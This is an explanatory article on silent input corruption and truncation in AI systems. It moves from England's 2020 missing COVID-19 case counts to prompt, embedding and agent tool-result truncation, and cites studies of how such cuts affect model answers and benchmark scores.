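# Silent Input Corruption and Truncation in AI Systems

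## What reaches the model and when a loss is silent

Silent input corruption occurs when an AI system answers from something other than the material its user meant it to use, and nothing signals the difference. The cause is usually ordinary, such as a length limit that removes the end of a document, a program that misreads a digit in a scan, or a summary that leaves out an instruction the user gave an hour earlier. The simplest case is truncation, which means discarding the part of an input that exceeds a limit. The answer can read well and still be wrong, because the fault arose before the model began writing.

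The problem is older than language models. Any system that passes data through several programs before someone acts on it can lose part of the data on the way. One well-documented example involves spreadsheets and no AI.

### The missing COVID-19 results

Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, England's daily counts of new COVID-19 cases left out 15,841 positive cases, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). Of these, 11,968 should have appeared in the last three days. Laboratories sent files of results to Public Health England (PHE), where an automated process loaded them into a central system. That system fed both the public dashboard and NHS Test and Trace, whose staff contacted infected people to find out whom they had met. The missing records reached neither. The patients still got their results in the normal way and on time,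 as health secretary Matt Hancock stressed in his statement to Parliament, *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, so none of them had a late result to complain about.

Accounts differ on what caused the loss. BBC News reported in *Excel* that PHE's developers had picked XLS, a spreadsheet format from 1987, for the templates that collected the results. An XLS template holds about 65,000 rows, compared with 1,048,576 in a modern Excel sheet, according to The Conversation. Each test took up several rows, so a template was full at about 1,400 cases, and the process left off any further cases. Those figures imply about 46 rows per case, which is more than "several" suggests. Baroness Harding, who led NHS Test and Trace, denied that an old format was the cause in a letter to a Commons committee dated 12 October, which UK Parliament published. She wrote that rising test volumes had pushed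 some Excel files over a size threshold and that the process had not uploaded them.

In the first account the process truncated files, whereas in the second it dropped entire files. PHE had confirmed Harding's account, though she also wrote that the full review of the incident was still under way. The row limit is best described as the widely reported cause, not an established one.

According to both accounts, no error message stopped the process. The central system received valid records, but fewer than the laboratories had sent. The totals also looked believable. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) points out that the daily count passed 6,500 for the first time on 24 September and then stayed around 7,000 for a week, as it might have if the epidemic were levelling off. On 2 October the dashboard showed 6,968 new cases. The Times & Star reported that 4,786 were missing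 from that day's figure, so the published number was about 41% too low. When MPs asked for diagrams of the government's other data systems, in case there were similar hidden faults, Hancock replied that a maximum file size would not necessarily appear on such a chart. He had a point, because a diagram can accurately show which system feeds which and still omit the file size limit.

PHE found the fault overnight on Friday 2 October, but did not say in its statement how it found it. By 1am on 3 October it had passed the outstanding cases to the contact tracers. It then began splitting large files into smaller ones.

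The harm caused by the delay is harder to estimate, and the two main studies reach very different results. By chance, the loss affected some areas more than others, so the economists Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, used it as a natural experiment and compared badly affected areas with otherwise similar ones. They put the missing cases at around 15 to 20% of all cases in the period. Their *Non-Technical Summary* gives their most conservative estimates as more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 additional deaths.

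Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event...*, followed people instead of areas. They started from 15,861 affected records, 20 more than the official count, and compared the cases behind them with 43,742 unaffected cases from the same days. Contact tracing finished six days after the test in the affected group and three days after it in the comparison group. The delay seems to have let the virus spread somewhat further outside households. Among the non-household contacts of people infected by the affected cases, 7.9% caught the virus, against 5.9% in the comparison group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

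Findlater and colleagues suspect that the area-based estimate is too high, partly because infections were already rising, and faster in some regions than others. But their own method misses contacts whom people didn't name to the tracers. Still, 11 of the roughly 40,000 recorded contacts in the affected group died, even by the longer, 60-day definition. If the figure of 1,500 is right, nearly all of those deaths were among people whom the tracers never recorded or who were infected later in the chains of transmission. That is possible over the six weeks that Fetzer and Graeber studied, but it seems unlikely. In *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK...*, a review for the UK Health Security Agency, Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025) rated the person-level study as high quality and listed no other study of contact tracing that didn't rely on modelling.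 They still judged the evidence on tracing inconclusive. The three-day delay and some extra transmission are reasonably well established, but the size of the death toll remains uncertain.

### From source to delivered input

An AI system has the same structure as PHE's pipeline, with a language model at the end. The model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages the conversation history. When a user attaches a file, it goes to the harness first, and what the model receives depends on what the harness does with it.

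Suppose a clinic gives such a system a scanned 60-page patient record and asks whether the patient can safely take penicillin. Page 52 records a severe reaction to the drug.

The scan is a set of images, so a conversion program first turns it into text. The program may skip a handwritten note in the margin or read a 5 as a 6. If the text comes to 40,000 tokens and the harness passes on at most 32,000 tokens of any attachment, it keeps the first 32,000 and discards the rest, which here means pages 49 to 60. (Such a limit can be far below the model's context window, because longer inputs cost more and take longer.) The harness then assembles a prompt, the complete text that goes to the model, from the operator's standing instructions, the remaining pages, any earlier conversation and the question. A software fault at this step can omit an attachment or include an older version of it. The model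 processes the prompt as long arrays of numbers, and a defective chip or a bug in the serving software can corrupt those numbers even when the text was right. Finally, if the conversation runs long, the harness may replace its history with a summary, a step called compaction, so a record that reached the model intact for the first question may be reduced to two lines by the tenth.

A little notation makes it easier to say what has gone wrong. Call the source S: the original material that the user or institution meant the system to use. Call the delivered input D: what the model actually receives after every processing step. All the steps together make up a transformation T, so that

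D = T(S).

The model M takes the delivered input and the question q and produces an answer A:

A = M(D, q).

S does not appear in the second line. The source can affect the answer only through D.

Some difference between S and D is normal, and often intended. A loss matters when the part of S that is missing from D, or changed in it, would have changed the answer. One way to test this is to restore the original part and ask again several times, since a model's answers vary from run to run. The result depends on the question as much as on the cut. With the last 12 pages gone, the system can still give the patient's date of birth from page 1, but it can get the penicillin question dangerously wrong. The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to its importance, since perhaps a dozen of the 8,000 tokens removed here mattered.

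Even a better model cannot distinguish two records that become identical after truncation. Suppose two patients' records are identical up to page 48, but one has the penicillin reaction on page 52 and the other has no allergy at all. After the cut, both records yield the same D, so the model has the same chances of giving each possible answer for both patients, although the correct answers differ. Likewise, once two sources become identical at one step of the pipeline, they stay identical at every later step unless something goes back to the source. The most a better model could do is abstain, by declining to answer or saying that information is missing. Its input gives it a specific reason to abstain only if the cut left a trace, such as a sentence that breaks off or a footer that reads "page 48 of 60". Even when there is a trace, models often answer anyway.

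### Who gets the warning

A warning about lost input can go to the model, the operator who runs the system, or the reader who relies on the output. A loss can be silent to one of them and obvious to another. Without qualification, "silent loss" means a difference between the source and the delivered input that none of the three is warned about.

In the clinic's case, the harness might record in a log file that it cut an attachment. This can warn the operator, but it helps the doctor only if someone at the operator reads the log and tells her while the information is still useful. The harness might instead insert a marker into the prompt where the text stops. The model then has the information, but the doctor learns of the cut only if the model mentions it in the answer. Or the harness might show a banner on the screen. The doctor sees the banner, but the model has no access to the screen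 and answers as though the record were complete. If the doctor then pastes the answer into a referral letter, the letter's readers won't see the banner.

Until the night of 2 October, contact tracers, PHE and the public in England all worked from incomplete figures with no sign that results were missing. The dashboard later carried a note, quoted by the Times & Star, that the totals for 3 and 4 October were artificially high because they included the late cases. But anyone who had copied down the figure for 2 October a day earlier had a number that was far too low, with no note attached.

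### Loss and invention

An input can go wrong by being altered, truncated or misremembered, and a safeguard against one of these may do nothing about another. Altering changes content that still arrives, as when a dose of 5 mg in the scan becomes 50 mg in the delivered text. Truncating removes content, as with the 12 lost pages. Misremembering happens when a later summary or stored note drops or changes content that had already arrived. If the doctor mentions at the start that the patient is pregnant, and the compacted history leaves this out, the tenth answer may recommend a drug that the first would have ruled out. Comparing the lengths of the source and the delivered text would expose the missing pages but would be almost no help in finding the wrong dose.

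Models also make things up when their input is complete, which researchers usually call hallucination. Suppose the clinic's system answers that the record lists no drug allergies. The harness may have cut page 52, in which case the answer is a fair reading of the 48 pages the model received. Or all 60 pages may have arrived, and the model overlooked the entry or produced the sentence because records often contain one like it. The doctor sees the same answer either way and can't tell from its tone or fluency which happened.

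To find out, somebody has to look at the delivered input. If the penicillin reaction is in D, the fault lies with the model, and a better model or prompt may help. If the reaction is in S but missing from D, the clinic could switch to a better model and get the same answer. People who see only outputs can easily blame the wrong component, probably the model, because it is the part they interact with. The two failures can also occur together. If a model receives 48 pages and a request to summarise page 52, the missing page may lead it to invent a plausible summary.

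People can also cause such differences on purpose, for instance by planting hidden instructions in a document or withholding pages that count against them. An attacker chooses the change and tries to hide it, so a check that catches ordinary faults may miss it. The main subject here is accidental loss, caused for example by a limit, a bug or a bad scan.

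## Prompts and documents cut at a length limit

A context window usually has to hold the model's answer as well as the prompt. According to the University of New Mexico's *The context window* (2026), models from 2017 to 2019 had windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and leading models today have windows of 200,000 or even a million. But the limit that cuts a text is often much smaller, as in the clinic's case.

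When an input exceeds the limit, software can handle it in six main ways. The table shows what each would do to the clinic's 60-page record if only 48 pages fit.

| Policy | What disappears first | The penicillin entry on page 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | Nothing, but the request fails | Not delivered, and the caller gets an error |
| Drop the oldest messages | The earliest turns of the conversation | Lost if the doctor attached the record early on |
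| Keep the beginning | The end (pages 49 to 60) | Lost |
| Keep the end | The beginning (pages 1 to 12) and any instructions before it | Delivered |
| Remove the middle | Pages 25 to 36 | Delivered |
| Select passages | Whatever the software scores as least relevant | Delivered only if it scores well |

No truncation policy suits every document. The latest entries in a patient's record are often the ones that matter, which favours keeping the end, but a contract may define its terms on the first page. Removing the middle keeps both ends and would have kept page 52, but only by luck. If the reaction had been on page 30 instead, removing the middle would have been the only one of the three cuts to lose it.

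### Errors and selected passages

Rejecting overlong input is the safest policy, because the model never answers from part of the text. In OpenAI's *embedding long inputs*, a request of 10,001 tokens to a model with a limit of 8,192 fails, and the error message gives both numbers. Apple's on-device model seems to behave similarly. In *InferenceError referencing context length in FoundationModels framework*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer tried to tidy a transcript of about 29,000 characters and got an error about a 4,096-token limit.

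An error also has to be recognizable to the program that receives it. In streaming mode, where it sends the answer piece by piece, the open-source model server llama.cpp used to reject over-long prompts with a status code that means success and put the error in the response body. The patch *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* corrected this. Its author wrote that all other engines already returned an error code in this situation, but Ollama, discussed below, is an exception.

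Rejecting a prompt that is too long can also leave the calling program to make the cut. Modular's *PromptTooLongError* gives that program the prompt's length and the limit so that it can, for example, truncate the prompt and retry. If the program does this without telling anyone, the user is no better off than if the model's server had cut the text silently.

Files uploaded to a chat product raise the same problem. The product's harness may cut a file or pick passages from it before calling the model. The shortened request then fits within the length limit, so no error occurs. Knowing a provider's rule for developers who call its model directly therefore isn't enough to know what happens to an upload in its chat product, even when both use the same model.

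Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers developers an automatic truncation option. With it on, the software splits the attached documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the prompt fits, according to Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*. It never drops the last few messages of the conversation, and returns an error if those alone are too long. This is probably better than cutting at a fixed point, but the result depends on the ranking. If page 52 of the record mentions only "hives after amoxicillin", a ranking program may not connect it with a question about penicillin, although amoxicillin is a penicillin.

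### A prompt of 8,923 tokens

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. In one case it logged the message "truncating input prompt" with four values: limit=2048, prompt=8923, keep=5 and new=2048. The prompt had 8,923 tokens and the model received 2,048 of them, so the share lost was

(8,923 − 2,048) / 8,923 = 6,875 / 8,923 ≈ 77%.

The "keep" value helps to work out which tokens were kept. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, describes a similar setting as the number of prompt tokens to retain when the software has to discard others. Ollama fills the rest of the window from the end of the text, so the model received the first five tokens (about four English words) and the last 2,043, but not tokens 6 to 6,880. If the user had typed an instruction and then pasted in a long document, the instruction was lost along with most of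 the document. A model that receives only the end of a document and no request may well summarise it, whatever the user asked for.

A much smaller cut can do the same damage. In the 2024 forum thread *Odd response dependent on file size*, a user thought that a model was ignoring instructions. The log recorded that Ollama had cut the prompt from 2,390 tokens to 2,048, and the user concluded that the instruction was in the missing 14%.

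Ollama writes the log line on the machine it runs on. Someone who runs it on a laptop can open the log, if they know to look. If a company runs Ollama behind an application, its operators can find the line by reading the log, but the application's users can't see it. The model never receives the line in either case. According to Ollama's interface reference, the response it returns to a calling program has a field for why the model stopped writing, but none for a shortened prompt.

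Cutting a long conversation can leave even less of a record. Ollama's chat code first drops whole messages, starting with the oldest, but keeps the system messages (the operator's instructions) and the latest message. It records this only in its debugging log, which is normally off.

Ollama raised its default context window from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 in version 0.6.7, according to *ollama*, a code change by tidely to another program that relied on the old value. The default now depends on the computer's graphics memory. Ollama's *Context length* gives 4,000 tokens for less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for 24 to 48 GiB and 256,000 above that. An ordinary laptop therefore gets 4,000 tokens, far below the 64,000 that the same page recommends for web search, agents and coding. However, Ollama's *FAQ* still gives a flat 4,096, and an outdated copy that is still online gives 2,048.

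The larger default didn't end the truncation. In October 2025, a user of RAGFlow, a program for asking questions about documents, had set its maximum to 8,192 tokens, but Ollama was still running with 4,096. The user's log, posted in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, showed that Ollama had cut less than 6% of a 4,339-token prompt. The user blamed the missing instruction for the model's made-up answers. Curiositry (2026), in *How to increase Ollama context length*, found that a text-recognition model returned empty output at the default of 4,096 tokens but produced text at 10,240. Setting the window through the documented environment variable made no difference, and Curiositry complained that silent truncation made it hard to know what value to choose.

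Developers now have some control through optional "truncate" and "shift" switches in Ollama's interface. The description of "shift" implies that turning it off produces an error. Warnings to users came later. On 27 March 2026, Ollama added one for local models with windows below 64,000 tokens. Its list of code changes shows that a "context length warnings change" was reversed the next day, so the warning may have lasted only a day.

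### Text cut before a search

A cut can also prevent a search from finding the right document. An embedding model turns text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To search a large collection, software typically splits the documents into chunks, computes a vector for each, and looks for those closest to the vector of the user's question. If the embedding model receives only the first half of a chunk, the vector represents only that half, and a search for something in the second half may miss the chunk.

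Elsner reported a case of this in XWiki, a program for running wikis. The software split documents into chunks of up to 2,000 characters, but the embedding model's window was 256 word pieces, which are a kind of token. Only about the first half of each chunk fitted in the window. The search returned complete chunks, so anyone inspecting them would have seen nothing wrong. Elsner suggested a warning whenever the chunk size exceeds the model's window.

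Policies for embeddings vary as much as those for prompts. OpenAI's embedding models reject over-long text, as noted above. For NVIDIA's models, LangChain returns an error by default but can be set to cut text from the start or the end. Ollama's embedding interface also has a truncation option. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts and serves open models, the developer alvarobartt proposed making truncation the default in its embedding server so that fewer installations would fail under the standard settings. That is a real benefit, but users complain the same day if a server won't start, while they may not notice half-indexed chunks for months.

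### A poem with its opening missing

In April 2026, faculty at the University of New Mexico tested how such cuts affect answers. They gave Oscar Wilde's *The Ballad of Reading Gaol*, which has six parts and about 5,215 tokens, to the model Qwen3 14B through Ollama, and varied only the size of the context window. The answers showed that Ollama had discarded the beginning of the poem, although the faculty had expected to lose the end.

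They first asked for a one-sentence summary of each part. With 8,192 tokens the whole poem fitted and the summaries were accurate. With 4,096 tokens the model attached its summaries to the wrong parts, off by about one. With 2,048 tokens it still wrote six plausible summaries, although by the University of New Mexico's token counts only the last three parts could have fitted. (The exercise's write-up also describes the model as having had almost none of the poem, which is hard to square with its own estimate of 39%.)

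The model was also asked what the poem argues about prisons. At 2,048 tokens, its answer was coherent and had no obvious mistakes, but it came almost entirely from Part V, where Wilde attacks the prison system directly. It left out the story of the condemned man, which gives that attack its force. A reader could check the quotation the model invented in reply to a different question against the poem, but nothing in the answer about prisons would prompt a reader to check it.

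The exercise used one small model and one poem, which is famous enough that the model may have learned parts of it in training. Even with a 16,384-token window, the model got a question about the middle of the poem wrong, so a larger window doesn't guarantee that a model will use what it receives.

### When benchmarks delete the evidence

Researchers often shorten inputs deliberately to measure how models cope with long texts. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows that the results depend heavily on what researchers remove. Its two main benchmarks are BABILong and GraphWalks. In BABILong, models answer questions about simple facts, such as which room Mary went to, that are hidden among passages from books. In GraphWalks, models receive a list of the connections in a network and must identify which points a search of limited depth reaches.

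Arjmandi shortened each text in two ways. The naive method removes the middle. For a text of length L and a retained fraction α, it keeps the first αL/2 and the last αL/2, so at α = 0.25 the model gets the first and last eighths. The distractor-aware method identifies the evidence needed for the answer and removes only other text. In BABILong, that evidence is every sentence that states one of the hidden facts. In GraphWalks, it is every connection leading out of a point reachable from the start. He checked these definitions against the benchmarks' answers, not against what a model could solve.

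The table gives the share of BABILong questions that four models answered correctly, over 240 questions each. The full-text scores come from the naive runs, and full-text scores from the other runs differed by at most 0.012.

| Model | Full text | 25% kept, middle removed | 25% target, evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
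| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

The naive cut made all four models worse, but shortening the input while keeping the evidence significantly improved the two weaker models and barely changed the two stronger ones. The naive results alone would therefore be misleading about the effect of input length. On GraphWalks, the naive cut again hurt every model, while the other method made no significant difference to any of them.

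The naive cut did worse because it removed evidence. At 25%, it left all the facts intact in 0.8% of the BABILong texts, and enough connections to work out the answer in 26% of the GraphWalks texts. The BABILong figure somewhat overstates the loss, since a question may need only one or two of the facts, which is presumably why Opus still got 28% right. The compared texts also weren't always the same length, because a quarter of the BABILong texts consist only of facts and the distractor-aware method had nothing to remove from them. But the difference is just as clear in long texts. On the simplest questions at 32,000 tokens, Opus's score fell from 0.95 to 0.30 with the middle removed, and only from 1.00 to 0.95 with the evidence kept.

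Ordinary software can't use the second method, because it requires knowing in advance which sentences contain the answer. Even with that knowledge, choosing what to keep can lower a model's score. In a third benchmark, where a model must reproduce an earlier reply from a long conversation, Sonnet's score fell by 0.112 although the reply was still in the input. Arjmandi suspects the model needed some of the surrounding conversation.

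A fourth benchmark, Oolong, contains questions such as which label occurs most often in a long list, so every item counts. Arjmandi scored the models against only the items they had received, and truncation made no significant difference. But an answer that is correct for those items can still mislead a user who wants to know about the whole list. With the middle removed and 25% kept, the right answer for the remaining items matched the right answer for the whole list in only 73% of cases. The match was 94% even without a cut, so part of the gap seems to come from how the study recomputed the answers.

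### Truncation as a flaw in published research

Truncation has also weakened research on software security. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. It looked for cases in which researchers had to cut the input because the model's context window was too small for the task. It found the problem throughout 14 papers, in parts of another four, and probably in six more, for a total of 24 papers, or a third. It also gives a figure of 28%, which is the share without the four partly affected papers. Only 10 of the 24 papers discussed the problem.

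The effect is easiest to see in vulnerability detection, where a model reads a piece of code and decides whether it contains a security flaw. Eight of the review's 15 papers on this task used at least one model with a window of 512 tokens or less. Evertz and colleagues measured the vulnerable functions (self-contained blocks of code) in three standard datasets and found that about half were longer than 512 tokens, from 42% in one dataset to 65% in another. In one real case, CVE-2014-2669, the line that causes the flaw comes after the first 512 tokens. When the flaw is cut off like this, a model is marked wrong if it correctly finds no flaw in the code it received, and marked right if it answers "vulnerable".

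Evertz and colleagues counted long functions, not functions whose flaw had been cut off, so the figure of one half is not an estimate of how many test results are wrong. They also didn't measure how much the published scores would change. On the other hand, some flaws depend on code outside the function, which would be missing even if the whole function fit in the window. Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the model's window, count how often inputs exceed it and assess how the cuts affect the results.

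## Tool results cut before an agent reads them

An agent collects much of its input while it works, so nobody can check the length of that input beforehand. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop so that it can use tools, such as a file reader or a database query. The model can only write text, so it requests a tool by writing a tool call, which gives the tool's name and settings. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model, which writes either another call or a final answer. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls one round of this a step.

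Tool results can be very long. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, report that 28% of calls to a tool that fetches proposed code changes returned more than 8,000 tokens, as did 37% of calls to a tool that lists large pieces of planned work. A long result also adds to the cost of every later request, because the harness re-sends it each time (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026). Many harnesses therefore limit the length of each result. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness for their experiments that caps every result at 24,000 characters. SWE-agent, a coding agent, allows 100,000 by default, according to *TurnCost* (2026).

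### Cutting by characters and cutting by rows

Many tools return JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. Suppose the clinic's agent looks up a patient and the database tool returns this result, which is exactly 100 characters long:

```
{"medications":["metformin","ramipril","atorvastatin","aspirin"],"allergies":["penicillin","latex"]}
```

If the harness keeps the first 60 characters, the model receives this:

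```
{"medications":["metformin","ramipril","atorvastatin","aspir
```

The agent receives three complete medicine entries, but the allergies and the name of their field are missing. The text is also no longer valid JSON, because the last string and the brackets are not closed. A program loading it would stop with an error, but a language model can continue and answer from the text that remains. The tool always writes its fields in the same order, so this cut removes the allergies of every patient who takes enough medicines.

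A row-aware cut shortens each list by complete entries and then closes the brackets. Within the same 60 characters it could deliver this:

```
{"medications":["metformin"],"allergies":["penicillin"]}
```

The model now receives the penicillin allergy, but only because it comes first in its list, and two more medicines are missing. The result also looks complete, so the loss may be harder to notice than a word that breaks off. A row-aware cut therefore needs to include a count of what it left out. DataRobot, an AI software company, publishes a version that keeps the first five entries of each list by default and adds a marker with the number omitted. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instead describes replacing an oversized result with a valid JSON object that contains the beginning and end of the result, its original length and a truncation marker.

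### An agent that reads kernel traces

In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured how much their own agent lost to truncated tool results. The agent diagnoses faults from kernel traces, detailed records of activity in the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers knew the right answers because they had injected the faults themselves. Their harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each tool result.

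Over 720 runs, the tools returned 11,189 results. The harness cut 3,827 of them (34%), and every cut result became invalid JSON. The context window had plenty of room, since the largest prompt in any run used about 23,000 of its 400,000 tokens, or 5.75%.

Which parts of a result the model lost depended on their position. Some results contained an early list and a late list of containers, the isolated units in which servers run programs. In 742 calls whose results the harness had cut, the model received the early list 99.3% of the time and the late list 4.7% of the time. A fault that starts a new process shows up in the early list, but a fault in a container that was already running shows up only in the late one. The agent scored between 40 and 55 out of 60 on faults that start a new process, and between 0 and 24 on faults in containers that were already running.

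Sehgal and colleagues treat this cut as one of five boundaries where a harness determines what reaches the next stage. Their agent splits an investigation among several workers, each with a step limit, and a final phase writes the verdict.

| Boundary | What should cross it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Produce to deliver | A tool's result, as text for the model | The harness cut 34% of results |
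| Deliver to act | Evidence that a worker can act on | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly the step limit |
| Act to retain | The worker's earlier history | In a single comparison, raising the history limit from 80,000 to 150,000 characters increased token use from 303,000 to 545,000 |
| Retain to transfer | The worker's findings, for the final phase | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing |
| Transfer to persist | Findings for later runs | Nothing crosses, because the researchers kept runs independent |

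A cut tool result or a missing worker report removes evidence that already existed, whereas a step limit prevents further work and a long history mainly makes a run expensive. The loss of a report is also silent, because the final phase can't distinguish a worker that found nothing from one that failed to report.

To summarise how much of an agent's work is useful, the researchers propose a measure called yield:

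yield = findings recorded / computations run.

An agent that runs 18 computations and records 11 findings has a yield of 11/18, or 0.61. Yield doesn't measure whether the findings were relevant. An agent that lost half its input could also have a high yield if it stopped early. The researchers also count how often each field reaches the model, which measures lost input more directly.

### What happened when the researchers put the cut back

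To test whether the cut affected the answers, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then reintroduced its defects one at a time. The repaired version cut tool results by rows and passed findings on automatically. They kept the agent, model, tools and task the same, and wrote down their predictions before each batch of runs. An answer counted as correct only if the agent named the culprit in its answer field. An earlier scoring program had accepted any mention of the culprit, which raised one configuration's score from 2 to 14 out of 15 before the researchers caught the mistake.

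The table covers faults caused by a process that started during the recording. The agent worked on each of the five recordings three times (twice in the last row). All figures except the correct answers are medians per run.

| Harness | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14/15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Cut by characters | 15/15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | 5% more |
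| Cut by characters, fields in reverse order | 15/15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | 14% more |
| Fields in reverse order, no cut | 10/10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | 12% fewer |

The cut made the agent do more work but didn't reduce its accuracy. Tool calls rose by 28% with the fields in their usual order and by 43% with the order reversed, and the number of computations roughly doubled. The agent still recorded 11 findings in each case, so the number of findings per computation fell by about half. Token use rose much less.

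Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because it moved the list naming the culprit from the part the harness kept to the part it deleted. The culprit did vanish from every listing, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. It was the busiest process in the trace, with 14% of all kernel events, so it appeared in the top rows of every sorted table the agent made. The researchers conclude that a cut harms the answer only when the agent has no other way to find it. The explanation is sensible, but they arrived at it after their prediction failed, and these runs didn't test it.

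A recording from a real deployment of 21 containers came closer to testing the effect of the cut. The service the agent had to find was already running when the trace began. It was one of five Java containers, each responsible for about 1.4% of kernel events, so it didn't stand out. The tool's listing was 33,370 characters long, 5.6 times the limit. The first 6,000 characters, which were all the agent received, included 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which held the evidence. The agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut.

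This result is in the expected direction but is weak evidence. If the cut made no difference, all three correct answers would still fall among the six repaired runs about 12% of the time. All 11 runs also used the same recording, and the other three repaired runs failed for reasons unrelated to lost data.

Sehgal and colleagues don't claim that the cut caused the accuracy gap in the original 720 runs. Faults in containers that were already running may be harder to find in a kernel trace, which was the researchers' explanation before they looked at what the model received. They also added two analysis tools when they first repaired the harness, so any later improvement could have come from the tools. The controlled experiment removed that problem but found no loss of accuracy. The cut probably explains some of the gap, since the agent rarely received the list that contained the culprit, but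 nobody knows how much.

### How often results are cut

The 34% figure doesn't hold for other runs of the same agent. Sehgal and colleagues also applied both kinds of cut to 864 tool results from 31 runs. Only 2.5% of the results broke under the character cut, and none broke under the row-aware one. Sehgal and colleagues could run this test because their logs held the full results. *Harness or Model?* (2026) kept only 2,000-character previews and couldn't establish whether its limit had ever applied.

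The researchers don't explain why the two rates are so far apart, but the rates come from different runs and depend heavily on which tools the agent calls. In the replay, the character cut broke 50% of process listings and 43% of the outputs from the agent's own analyses, but only 1% of small summaries. Overall, it broke about 22 of the 864 results (2.5%), so process listings can have made up at most about 5% of the total. An agent that calls for listings more often, or works with larger traces, will lose far more. Neither rate is a good guide to other agents, and an average across all tools can hide a tool whose output is broken half the time.

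To find out whether other software cuts results the same way, the researchers read the current code of seven agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. Two cut by position. langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters of tool output that it has converted to text, and smolagents removes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool output at all, so the context window is the only limit. One shortens only its own diagnostic records. The last has a component for command-line output that cuts by complete lines and reports the cut.

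Supermodel Tools' *_truncate()*, a page that documents LangChain's source code, shows a function that shortens a text by keeping its start. The function belongs to code that formats messages as XML, so if it is the function the survey found in langchain-core, an ordinary LangChain agent may still receive its tool results in full. The survey establishes that popular libraries contain code that cuts text unsafely, but not how many deployed agents use it.

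### Saving long results to a file

A harness can avoid deleting anything by saving a long result to a file and giving the model a preview and the file's location. Joshi recommends always keeping the full output retrievable in this or a similar way. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) leaves a 500-character preview in the conversation. The harness in *ProgramDistill* (2026) shows the first 20,000 characters and makes the rest available in segments of 15,000.

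The model then has to fetch the rest, and often it doesn't. Petrova and colleagues found no request for a second part of a long result in their logs, although two other sets of logs did contain such requests. Fan and colleagues gave models a tool for recalling stored results, and in 36 of 64 experimental settings no model ever used it. The tool didn't improve accuracy on average. But their harness stored only older results that the model had already been able to read, so the models had less reason to retrieve them.

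*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) compared pasting tool results into the conversation with letting the agent look up parts of them. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator whose reports ran up to 846,800 characters. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the conversation, keeping only the first and last 50,000 characters if it was longer than 100,000. In the other, the harness saved the full report and gave the agent a table of contents, which it could use to choose which lines to read.

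The searchable version lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and by 7.9 for GPT-5.2, although the drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable change. A version with keyword search instead of a table of contents produced a similar loss in the two weaker GPT models.

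The three GPT models never opened the report in 42 to 60% of runs. They answered instead from a second file, defined by the agent, where PHREEQC can write chosen values. This file contains the same values as the report but with more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut it to 2.750 instead of rounding, and chose that wrong option.

The simulator is deterministic, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check what each agent had computed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had computed the right value about as often in both conditions. On 131 questions, they then froze GPT-5.2's work after its first successful simulation and continued from there three times with each version of the report. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the searchable one. Only the delivery of the report differed, so this is better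 evidence of cause than the kernel-trace study has for its accuracy gap.

Most of that loss came from reports that were never truncated. For the 115 reports short enough to paste whole, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 65.2%. For the 16 that the harness had to cut, accuracy was 41.7% with the cut report and 37.5% with the complete, searchable one. Sixteen questions are too few to show which is better for very long reports, but access to the full text did not improve accuracy on these.

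Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but they almost stopped skipping the report when told that it was the authoritative file. With that instruction, they answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. GPT-5.2 became as accurate as it had been with pasted reports, while GPT-5.1 remained about five points below. Pasting every report that fitted and saving only the longer ones worked about as well for these two models, and it doesn't require the harness to identify which of a tool's files is authoritative.

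The size of the effect probably depends on the task, since a single digit here separated right answers from wrong ones. Earlier comparisons that Zhang and colleagues cite also had mixed results. In one, delivering search results as files lowered accuracy in nine of ten harness-model combinations. In another, delivering a database's description as files slightly helped the strongest models and hurt open-weight ones.

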